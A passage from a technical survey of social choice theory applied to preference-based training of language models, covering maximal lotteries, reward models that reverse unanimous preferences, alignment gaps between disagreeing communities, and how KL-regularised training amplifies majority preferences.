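The conflict between Condorcet's principle and population-consistency disappears if a rule may return a lottery, meaning a fixed probability for each answer. Let $M(x,y)$ be the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is a *maximal lottery* if, for every other lottery $q$,

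$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0$$

A maximal lottery can be understood as a strategy in a game where two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer the majority prefers collects the margin from the other. The strategy never loses on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and linear programming can find it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In community Y, it chooses each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent who always names c, that strategy loses 2 with a, wins 2 with b and draws with c, for an average of zero.

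Population-consistency follows because margins add when communities merge. If, in both X and Y, $p$ has an expected margin of at least zero against every $q$, then the same is true in their union.

The nine-voter example doesn't refute this, because under maximal lotteries the two communities no longer share a choice that the union would have to preserve. The maximal lottery is "always a" for X, an even three-way mixture for Y and "always c" for the union. A rule that declares a three-way tie in Y accepts a as a winner in its own right, but maximal lotteries don't accept "always a" in Y, since "always c" beats it by two votes.

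Maximal lotteries can fail the stricter reinforcement axiom, but only at ties. For example, the even mixture is the only maximal lottery in Y and in a mirror-image community with every member's ranking reversed. If the two merge, every margin is zero, so every other lottery becomes maximal too.

### Why only maximal lotteries qualify

Many rules satisfy population-consistency, including Borda. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) adds a condition called *composition-consistency*, which concerns variants of an answer, such as two wordings of the same advice. Answers are variants if no one ranks any other answer between them. The condition requires that adding a variant not change the probability of any unrelated answer, and that the variants split their combined probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options.

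Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and selects that person's first choice, violates composition-consistency. Let b and b′ be variants, and suppose three people rank b>b′>a, two rank a>b′>b, and one ranks a>b>b′. Random dictatorship gives a and b probability 1/2 each and b′ zero. If b and b′ were the only options, it would give them 2/3 and 1/3, because four of the six people prefer b. Composition-consistency therefore requires 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. A maximal lottery satisfies composition-consistency because it gives b all of the variants' share, just as it would if b and b′ were the only options.

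Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent. The theorem assumes that the outcome responds continuously to the votes, that ties are rare, and that a lone voter choosing between two options gets the preferred one. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out every other rule. Any other rule that met both consistency conditions would have to return an even mixture of several answers across a whole region of possible electorates. That region would include electorates with a Condorcet winner, for which the rule would also have to return that winner with certainty. The rule would then be tied across a whole region, which contradicts the assumption that ties are rare.

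The original proof describes an electorate by the fraction of people who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. It replaces the assumption about rare ties with the requirement that adding one suitable voter can break any tie. With an odd number of voters, there is always exactly one maximal lottery. The theorem still requires infinitely many possible answers. If the number is finite, other rules can satisfy both conditions, but the lotteries they return are approximately maximal. Any limit on the length of a chatbot's answers makes their number finite, so for language models the theorem determines the rule only approximately.

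The condition about variants matters for language models because they can word one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under standard Bradley–Terry reward learning, adding near-duplicates of one answer, such as paraphrases, can change the scores of others. Exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can still shift them, however close the wording. People won't always place two paraphrases next to each other in their rankings, and when they don't, composition-consistency doesn't apply.

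### Should a model randomise its answers?

Training a model towards a maximal lottery is feasible. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and trains a policy against rival policies. The goal is a policy whose answers are preferred to any rival's at least half the time. Halpern and colleagues note that, for a fixed prompt with finitely many answers and no drift penalty, this target is exactly the maximal lottery.

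Maura-Rivero and colleagues use cycles to argue for maximal lotteries. When three answers beat one another in a circle, random variation in training will probably give one of them a slightly higher reward, and optimisation then favours it as if people had preferred it. An even mixture of the three reflects the lack of agreement. Language models already sample their words at random, so they can produce a mixture without any new mechanism. The mixture also has a welfare guarantee, discussed in a later section. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine voting methods and lists maximal lotteries as the only one that respects Condorcet winners, duplicates and merged populations at once.

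People may not accept the randomness. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial, and suggest using lotteries for frequent, low-stakes decisions instead, such as where coworkers eat lunch or which song a radio station plays next. A chatbot makes choices very frequently, but a user may ask an important question only once, such as whether to mix two medicines. That user doesn't benefit from the answers balancing out over a million other conversations.

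Maximal lotteries may involve little randomness, because they mix answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, and most real political elections seem to have one. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% with fifty. Open-ended prompts have far more than fifty possible answers, so cycles could be more common there, though many of those answers are bad enough to ignore.

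In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite objection, that maximal lotteries randomise too little to represent minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the maximal lottery gives that answer 100% of the time, and if its support falls to 49%, the lottery always gives the other. Maximal lotteries can also violate monotonicity, meaning that an answer may become less likely to be chosen when people rank it higher.

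Random dictatorship would give each answer as often as people rank it first, but Kim and colleagues show that no method can learn it from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose one person ranks a>b>c and another ranks c>b>a. Every pairwise vote is tied, as it would be if they ranked b>a>c and c>a>b instead. Random dictatorship should never give b in the first case and should give it half the time in the second, but the comparison data can't distinguish the two cases.

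A maximal lottery is therefore closer to majority rule with a sensible way of handling cycles than to proportional representation. A community that narrowly loses every head-to-head vote gets no more from it than from an ordinary majority vote.

### Counting communities and counting people

With only two answers there are no cycles, and Borda, majority rule and maximal lotteries all favour the same one. A conflict can still arise if each community first decides for itself and the communities then vote. Suppose three communities of 100 people choose between A and B:

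| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 51 | 49 | A |
| Community 2 | 51 | 49 | A |
| Community 3 | 0 | 100 | B |
| Everyone | 102 | 198 | B |

A wins two communities to one with the support of only 34% of the people. Population-consistency doesn't apply here because the communities disagree. With many communities of equal size, A could win with the support of just over a quarter of the population, by getting bare majorities in slightly more than half of the communities.

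Social choice theorists call this the referendum paradox. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives its probability as one in eight for three large, equal-sized districts, if every possible split within a district is equally likely. Real communities don't divide that way, so the figure is only evidence that the paradox doesn't require a very unusual set of votes.

A wins because two-level voting reduces each community to a single verdict, which makes 51–49 count as much as 100–0. Giving communities equal weight does not by itself produce this result, since averaging the three communities' percentages equally also gives A 34%. A developer could make the same reduction when preparing training data. A reward model fitted to one majority label per community puts A ahead by $\log 2$, or 0.69. A reward model fitted to the individual votes puts B ahead by 0.66, whether it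 weights people or communities equally. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the drift penalty is light ($\lambda = 0.1$), training with either reward model leads to a policy that gives the higher-scoring answer more than 99.8% of the time.

Weights can change the result when communities differ in size. In the nine-voter example, Y has twice as many members as X, and c wins if each person counts equally. If each community counts equally, X's margin for a over c cancels Y's margin for c over a, so a and c tie ahead of b and the inconsistency disappears. But that depends on the particular numbers: if X instead had five members, three ranking a>c>b and two ranking c>b>a, a would still win X but c would win the equally weighted union. No choice of weights makes Condorcet rules consistent in general. Borda and maximal lotteries preserve a shared choice under any fixed weights,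 since a weighted sum of scores or margins works as well as an unweighted one.

The result of two-level voting also depends on how the communities are drawn. If we divide the same 300 people so that each community contains 34 who prefer A, B wins all three. Brandl and colleagues mention such strategic partitioning as one reason to want population-consistency. A model that counts people equally, without first reducing each community to a single choice, gives the same answer however people are grouped.

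## Can a trained reward model reject an answer that everyone prefers?

It can, because a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so adjusting them to raise one answer's score also changes others. Even when every annotator judges every pair, this can violate *unanimity*, the requirement that an answer everyone prefers to another is ranked above it. If each answer's score could be set independently, the fitted model would rank answers by Borda score and so respect a preference that everyone shares.

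### Answers as points, voters as directions

Ge and colleagues study the problem in a model they call linear social choice. Take a language model, remove its last layer and freeze the rest. For each answer $y$ it now outputs a list of numbers, the feature vector $x_y$. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training can change only the weights $\theta$:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \sum_j \theta_j\, x_{y,j}$$

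Each voter has a private vector of weights $v$ and prefers $y$ to $z$ when $\langle v, x_y - x_z\rangle > 0$. This means the voter prefers whichever answer lies further in the direction of $v$ in feature space.

A linear reward model cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case with three answers and one feature, which has the values 0, 1 and 2 for those answers. A positive weight on the feature ranks the answers 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the model cannot produce the other four possible rankings.

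When all voters prefer one answer to another, a reward model is able to rank the pair correctly, because every voter's own weights do so. Ge and colleagues prove that training can still produce the wrong ranking. Their theorem covers any loss that is lower at some score gap than at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected answer's lead grows. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss and most of its common substitutes. For every such loss, there are answers and voters for which the best-fitting weights reverse a unanimous preference.

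The same construction violates *pairwise majority consistency*. This condition requires the fit to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can produce it.

### The counterexample

The proof uses two kinds of voter, with directions (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and six answers. Three of the answers, a′, b′ and c′, are near-copies of the other three, a, b and c. The published proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues note can be corrected. The version here moves c′ so that the argument works for the Bradley–Terry loss. Two voters have direction (1, 1), one has (−1, 0), and all three judge all fifteen pairs.

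| Answer | Features | Value to the two (1, 1) voters | Value to the (−1, 0) voter | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The voters disagree about fourteen of the pairs and agree only that c′ is better than c, but the fitted reward model ranks c above c′. If the two (1, 1) voters form one community and the third voter forms another, this is a reversal with perfectly even exposure.

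The fitted weights are about (0.456, 0.024), so the reward depends almost entirely on the first feature. On each disputed pair the vote is two to one, and the loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69. No scores can put a above b, b above c, and a above c all by that gap, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise spaces a, b and c evenly, which the first feature does by itself. Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than half the first. That would widen the gap between b and c relative to the gap between a and b, and worsen the fit on the disputed pairs. Raising c′ to a tie with c would add roughly 0.008 to the loss on those pairs and subtract about 0.002 from the loss on the agreed one.

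*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes this to a limit on the size of the weights. If all voters agreed about everything, larger weights would always reduce the loss. Disputed pairs limit how large the weights get, because the loss on a disputed pair rises when the gap between its two rewards becomes large in either direction. With their size limited, the weights must point in a direction that is a compromise among the pairs. Directions that many pairs share have more influence on that compromise, and so do pairs whose feature vectors are far apart. Here, the distance from a to c is a hundred times the distance from c to c′. The paper also shows that if the length of the weight vector is capped outright, the fitted model can contradict a voter's preferences even when that voter is the only one.

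In the table, the reward model ranks c′ only just below c, predicting that 49.9% of people prefer c′ when all of them do. The gap can be much larger. Suppose c′ moves to (−1, 2), which all three voters still prefer to c, and the dataset gains many more near-copies of a, b and c, placed so that the voters disagree about every pair among them. Everyone still judges every pair. As the copies multiply, the pairs that voters agree on become a vanishing share of the data, the fitted weights approach (0.47, 0), and the predicted share preferring c′ falls towards 38%. With a starting model that gives c and c′ equally often and a light drift penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), the optimal policy would give c more than 100 times as often as c′.

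### More flexible reward models

Replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial does not rule out these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy keep each voter's reward linear in the features but let the fitted reward be any polynomial up to a fixed degree. For every degree, they construct a case with only two features and three voters in which the best fit violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

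The construction needs more answers as the reward model becomes more flexible. For degree $d$ it uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten. If the answers are held fixed, a polynomial of high enough degree can score each one independently, and the reward model no longer rejects an answer that everyone prefers. The failure therefore depends on how flexible the reward model is relative to the number of answers it scores.

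They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of units between the features and the score. For any fixed number of units, two or more, the best fit can violate unanimity under some limit on the size of the parameters. This theorem doesn't cover majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks, and to transformers (the architecture behind language models) of any fixed size.

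They also suggest that the voters can be principles instead of people. In constitutional training, a written set of principles guides the comparisons, and each principle can act as a voter that favours, for example, the more helpful or the less toxic answer. A unanimity failure then means that an answer that is both more helpful and less toxic gets a lower reward than the other answer. This may be the more practical worry, since three principles will agree about a pair of answers far more often than a thousand people will.

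### Changing the comparisons

The budget account implies that the choice of comparisons matters. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for linear rewards, the best fit to an ideal dataset respects every unanimous preference, including preferences between answers that nobody compared. In this dataset, the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The result assumes that at least two voters have distinct directions, and it holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

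The proof relies on the symmetry of the data, which means that, for a fixed length of $\theta$, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that voter's direction. The contribution falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose $\theta$ violated a unanimous preference, so that some direction $x$ appealed to every voter but lowered the reward. Turning $\theta$ towards $x$ by the right amount would reduce its angle to every voter's direction and so lower the loss, which means $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

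Both conditions on the data matter. If the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, the Bradley–Terry fit can violate unanimity again. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to get, because reward models use hundreds or thousands of features and real answers won't differ in every combination of them equally often. A developer could reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, but Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons that would take.

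Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If voters' preferences point in only two directions, majority consistency makes the reward jump from one direction to the other when a narrow majority flips, much as a maximal lottery does. A developer might well prefer a reward between the two.

### Changing the rule

Another approach is to fit the reward model to the majority's verdict on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this secures majority consistency for linear rewards, but that no linear rule using only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. They place eight answers one unit from the origin along four axes, in both directions, and a ninth at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The ninth beats all the others by majority. But its score is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute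 weight, and one of the eight has exactly that higher score, so it ranks above the ninth. Whichever answer that is, every voter could prefer the ninth to it without changing any majority verdict, so a rule that uses only those verdicts can't detect the unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues therefore make unanimity a requirement of the rule. Their *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity) fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses from the answers that some linear reward could put there without breaking a unanimous preference, and takes the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if most voters do, and a winner never loses its place by gaining support.

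The rule takes fairly little computation, since the number of small optimisation problems it must solve grows with the square of the number of answers. Its guarantees depend on every voter's ranking being linear in the features. It also fails *separability*, the property that lets Kemeny's rule preserve a ranking on which two electorates agree. A linear form of Kemeny's rule keeps separability but loses unanimity, and when Ge and colleagues add unanimity as a constraint, it loses separability.

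Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear. They add an adjustment $\varepsilon_y$, called slack, to each answer's score:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle + \varepsilon_y$$

A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous preference, and every majority preference left after cycles are removed, holds by a set margin. A solution always exists, because enough slack can produce any ranking. But slack applies only to individual answers that people have already judged, so a new answer gets only the linear part of the score, which the guarantees don't cover. A second version of the program penalises mistakes in the linear part. This reduces those mistakes but doesn't rule them out, and it requires more slack.

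### Do large reward models fail this way?

Ge and colleagues prove that failures exist, as do Hollender and Kraiczy, but neither paper reports experiments. Nasipuri and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They used data that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four AI-written statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions at a time, turned the statements into feature vectors with a small language model, and fitted linear rewards. The table gives the share of preferences that each fit reversed. "Program" is the version that penalises mistakes in the linear part.

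| Features | Unanimous pairs: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs: program | Other majority pairs: Bradley–Terry | Other majority pairs: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 (all) | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

Unanimity failures become rarer as features are added, as the theory suggests. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reverses fewer unanimous pairs than the program in every row except the one with the full set of features, where the program reverses fewer.

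These percentages are weak evidence about how often the theorem's mechanism operates. The scores come from the data used for fitting, so they don't show what happens with new answers. The Bradley–Terry fit also capped each weight and ran for at most 100 optimisation steps, and either limit could have caused some of the reversals. "Everyone" here means five people, who would agree about a pair one time in sixteen if they all chose at random.

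Large reward models are probably better than the linear model at respecting unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features along with the last layer, so the model can learn to separate answers that a frozen embedding would place close together. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), richer features also expose more majority cycles, which no single score can fit. These cycles make the scores worse at predicting people's choices, but when each answer's score can be set freely, an answer that everyone prefers still scores higher than the alternative. If unanimity is the only concern, more flexibility should therefore be better.

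The proofs show that a reward model with low training loss can still fail to rank the answer everyone prefers higher, however much data there is. None of these works tests whether full-sized reward models fail this way often enough to matter. A test would need held-out pairs of answers on which a large and varied panel all agree. Ordinary prediction errors would also cause some reversals of the panel's ranking, so the tester would have to retrain the model without the disputed comparisons and see which reversals disappear.

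## What must one shared model give up when communities truly disagree?

Communities may still want different answers to the same prompt when the sampling is even and the reward model can give any answer any score. How much a shared model must then give up depends on whether each community insists on its favourite answer or only rules some answers out.

### When one policy can satisfy everyone

Start with communities that only rule answers out. For a given prompt, let $A_g$ be the set of answers that community $g$ accepts, and suppose that a policy satisfies $g$ if it never gives an answer outside that set. A single policy can satisfy all $N$ communities exactly when the sets have an answer in common:

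$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_N \neq \varnothing$$

If some answer is acceptable to every community, the policy can always give it. Otherwise, every answer is unacceptable to at least one community. Randomising doesn't help, because every answer the policy might give has to be acceptable to everyone.

Communities may be unable to share one model even when every pair of them has an acceptable answer in common. If one community accepts a and b, another accepts b and c, and a third accepts a and c, any two could share a model but all three could not. Pairwise overlap does guarantee an answer acceptable to all when the answers lie on a single scale, such as from brief to detailed, and each community accepts an unbroken stretch of it.

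*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single policy can be morally aligned with every cultural group. It uses the strict definition of alignment above, but formally assumes only that some answer to some prompt is acceptable to one group and unacceptable to another. This is much weaker than assuming that no answer is acceptable to all groups. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and one community accepts recipes with or without pork while another accepts only recipes without it. The paper's assumption holds, yet a model that always gives a pork-free recipe satisfies both communities. The conclusion does follow if the groups' acceptable sets have nothing in common, which is how the paper's prose describes them, but assuming that is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

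Habib and colleagues also want to stop a model from satisfying everyone by refusing to answer. Their formal condition excludes only answers that no group accepts, so a refusal that every group accepts would still pass. Whether it should pass probably depends on the prompt, since most communities would accept a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, but few would accept a refusal to discuss divorce.

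### When every community accepts only its own answer

In the harshest case Habib and colleagues consider, there are $N$ communities and $N$ answers, and each community accepts only its own. They argue that a policy maximising total welfare would give each answer with probability $1/N$ and so be misaligned with every community. They attribute this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about strategic voting. It shows that when three or more outcomes are possible, any rule that picks a single winner and isn't a dictatorship sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

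Maximizing total welfare doesn't single out the even split either. If a community's welfare is the probability that it gets its own answer, these probabilities add up to 1 under any lottery over the $N$ answers. A model that always gives the first community's answer therefore achieves the same total as the even split, and it satisfies one community completely. The reason to choose the even split is fairness, since it is the only lottery that makes the worst-off community as well off as possible. But under the strict definition of alignment, any policy that mixes two or more answers fails every community, because each one sometimes gets an answer it finds unacceptable.

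A softer version lets acceptance come in degrees. Each community rates its own answer 1 and every other answer $\varepsilon$, and a policy satisfies the community if the average rating of its outputs is at least $\tau$. Under the even split, each community's average is $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/N$. If $\tau$ is greater than $\varepsilon$ and the same for everyone, the policy fails every community when

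$$N > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\tau-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the limit is 2.25 communities. An even split gives two communities an average of 0.55 each, which satisfies them, but gives three only 0.40 each. Increasing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 raises the limit, and an even split then satisfies three communities with 0.53 each.

No other mixture of the three answers could satisfy all three communities at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the average across communities is 0.40 for every mixture. A policy that alternated between the first two communities' answers would satisfy both of them, at 0.55 each, but leave the third at 0.10. The developer therefore has to choose between treating the communities equally and satisfying as many as possible.

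The calculation also assumes that no compromise answer exists. If every community rated some other answer 0.6, a model could satisfy any number of them by always giving that answer.

### The alignment gap

A community can accept an answer and still prefer a different one. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore compare the shared model with the best model for each community. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual training objective computed with community $u$'s own reward, so that it equals the average reward minus the drift penalty. If $\pi_u$ is the policy that maximises $F_u$, the *alignment gap* is what the community loses by getting the shared policy instead:

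$$\text{gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{shared}})$$

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, derive an identity that gives the exact size of this loss:

$$\text{gap}_u = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{shared}} \,\|\, \pi_u\big)$$

A community's gap is zero only if the shared policy is identical to that community's best policy. Two communities with different best policies therefore can't both have a gap of zero, however the developer trains the model.

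Suppose members of the larger community choose A over B 80% of the time and members of the smaller one do so 20% of the time. The starting model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty weight is $\lambda = 1$.

| Smaller community's share of the data | Pooled share preferring A | Gap for the smaller community | Gap for the larger community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
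| 5% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The smaller community loses more as its share shrinks because the pooled preference moves away from its own. With two communities, the distance from one community's preference to the pooled preference is the distance between the two communities' preferences multiplied by the other community's share. In the second row, the smaller community's distance is 60 points times 0.8, or 48 points.

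The impossibility theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* extends this reasoning to many communities. Written with $\lambda$ for the penalty weight, it states that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{m}{64\,\lambda^2 L D^2}\; d_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the community's share of the data, and $d_u$ is its distinctiveness, defined as the distance between $u$ and a community $j$ at the opposite extreme, minus the greatest distance between $j$ and any community other than $u$. $D$ limits the length of the feature vectors, $m$ measures how independently the features vary, and $L$ is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer. The bound rises as a community becomes more distinctive or its share shrinks.

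The last step of the published proof is missing a square. Restoring it replaces $d_u(1-\eta_u)$ with $d_u^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which makes the bound smaller but does not change its direction.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences, a reward that is linear in fixed features, and a policy that gives every answer at least a minimum probability. It also assumes that one community is uniquely distant from the rest. If three communities were all equally far apart, $d_u$ would be zero and the bound would be trivial, although the exact identity shows that at least one of them must still have a nonzero gap. The bound is also a poor guide to the size of the loss, because a language model gives most possible answers a tiny probability, which makes $L$ very large and the guaranteed gap close to zero.

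### Positive reviews that could have been short

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the theorem by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and always chose the more positive review. The other 20% came from a simulated minority that always chose the shorter one. Standard RLHF produced reviews that were very positive and too long.

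But a review can be both positive and short, so one answer could have suited both communities. Another training method in the same paper, which gives priority to the worst-off group, produced such reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a single pooled reward can neglect a minority, but it doesn't show that a single policy has to neglect one.

In a larger experiment, the groups wanted nearly opposite things. GPT-4 played annotators who wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and others who wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on each of several mixtures and tested how often it predicted each group's choices:

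| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes with the first step away from balanced data. When a minority supplies a third of the data, the predictions it gets are already slightly less accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. The policies trained on these rewards showed a smaller effect. Their win rate against the starting model, among judges who wanted PhD-level answers, fell from 52% at 1:1 to 45% at 10:1. The test used only 50 prompts, so that drop amounts to three or four answers.

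### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The policy step can add to the imbalance even when the reward model predicts the pooled choices perfectly. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the optimal policy's odds of giving A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In the earlier example, 60% of people liked direct answers, which gives odds of 1.5. With an even starting model and $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, which raises those odds to about 58, so the model gives direct answers about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1.

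| Share preferring A | Outputs giving A, $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The starting model can offset a majority's preference. If it gave B 98.3% of the time, training on the 60% majority with $\lambda = 0.1$ would end in an even split between the two answers. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

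When there are more than two answers, one can dominate without majority support. Slocum and colleagues show that if a single set of scores fits everyone's choices, the policy raises each answer's share of first choices to the power $1/\lambda$. They imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose raising the minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and with an even starting model, the policy would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. It would recommend an answer with 30% support about as often if seven rivals had 10% each.

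In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) find that under common settings, including a weak penalty, the distribution that maximises the training objective is itself concentrated. Better optimisation would therefore bring the model closer to that distribution rather than remove the concentration.

Dierking and colleagues looked for the effect in a trained model. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two options on opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. To simulate disagreement, they labelled most training questions in favour of one side and a random 25% or 45% in favour of the other. They then trained reward models on these labels and used them to train Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta. The table gives the share of new questions on which the model was more likely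 to choose the side that most labels favoured.

| Labels for and against the favoured side | Strong penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) | Very weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 47% | 70% |

A three-to-one majority had about the same effect as unanimity. Part of the amplification happened in the reward models, before the policy step. Those trained on 75–25 labels scored the favoured side higher on nearly every question, not just three quarters of them. The 55–45 reward models barely separated the two sides, which explains the weaker result in the last row. Each setting had only one training run per value and side, and the penalty in the right-hand column is far below the usual range.

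### Answering in proportion

The obvious alternative is to give each answer as often as people prefer it. For two answers and an even starting model, $\lambda = 1$ does this. But a penalty that heavy also keeps the model close to its starting point in every other respect, including its faults. Slocum and colleagues avoid this by splitting the penalty in two. One part, with weight $\alpha$, rewards variety, and the other, with weight $\beta$, discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give:

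$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

Standard training sets the two weights equal. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and keeping $\beta$ small makes the outputs nearly proportional to preferences, with only slight influence from the starting model.

But proportional answering gives fewer users the answer they want. Suppose 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and the model doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to. The amplified policy gives about 60% of users the answer they want, and the proportional policy gives 52%. Users who want A get it 60% of the time instead of 98%, while users who want B get it 40% of the time instead of under 2%.

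Amplification is also the better policy if everyone would prefer the same answer on reflection and the 60–40 split comes from mistakes. Always following the majority then filters out errors that proportional answering would reproduce. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random noise. In their experiments, settings between the standard method and full proportionality worked best. The right amount of amplification therefore depends on how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

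### What the impossibility results leave open

If a set of answers contains no acceptable compromise, the set may be too small. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to extend it, such as presenting a few answers side by side or writing a statement that people with different views can endorse. A community that rejects the other side's answer might accept a response that sets out both, but this doesn't help if the community objects to the other view appearing at all.

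Pairwise comparisons may fail to identify a compromise even when one is available. If two equally large communities rank three answers in opposite orders, with the same compromise in the middle, every pairwise vote is tied, as in the random dictatorship example. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for the three answers then gives each one a third of the time. Each community therefore gets its least favourite answer in a third of conversations, although both would have accepted the compromise every time. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they find acceptable, as well as which they prefer.

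A model can also give different answers to different users, so communities don't have to agree on one answer. This resolves the conflict only if each community cares solely about the answers its own members receive. But a community that considers certain advice morally wrong may not want the model to give it to anyone.

Strong training towards one side can make a model worse at adapting to users. In another experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to imitate only answers from one side of each value, then told it which side to take. The share of new multiple-choice questions on which it could take either side when instructed fell from 88% before training to 0.9% afterwards. It had mostly lost the ability to tell which option matched the other side. The loss was milder when the model answered in its own words, and it still leaned towards the requested side on average. A short round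 of training on matching options to sides raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, and the model still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

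## Do pooled comparisons reveal what is best on average?

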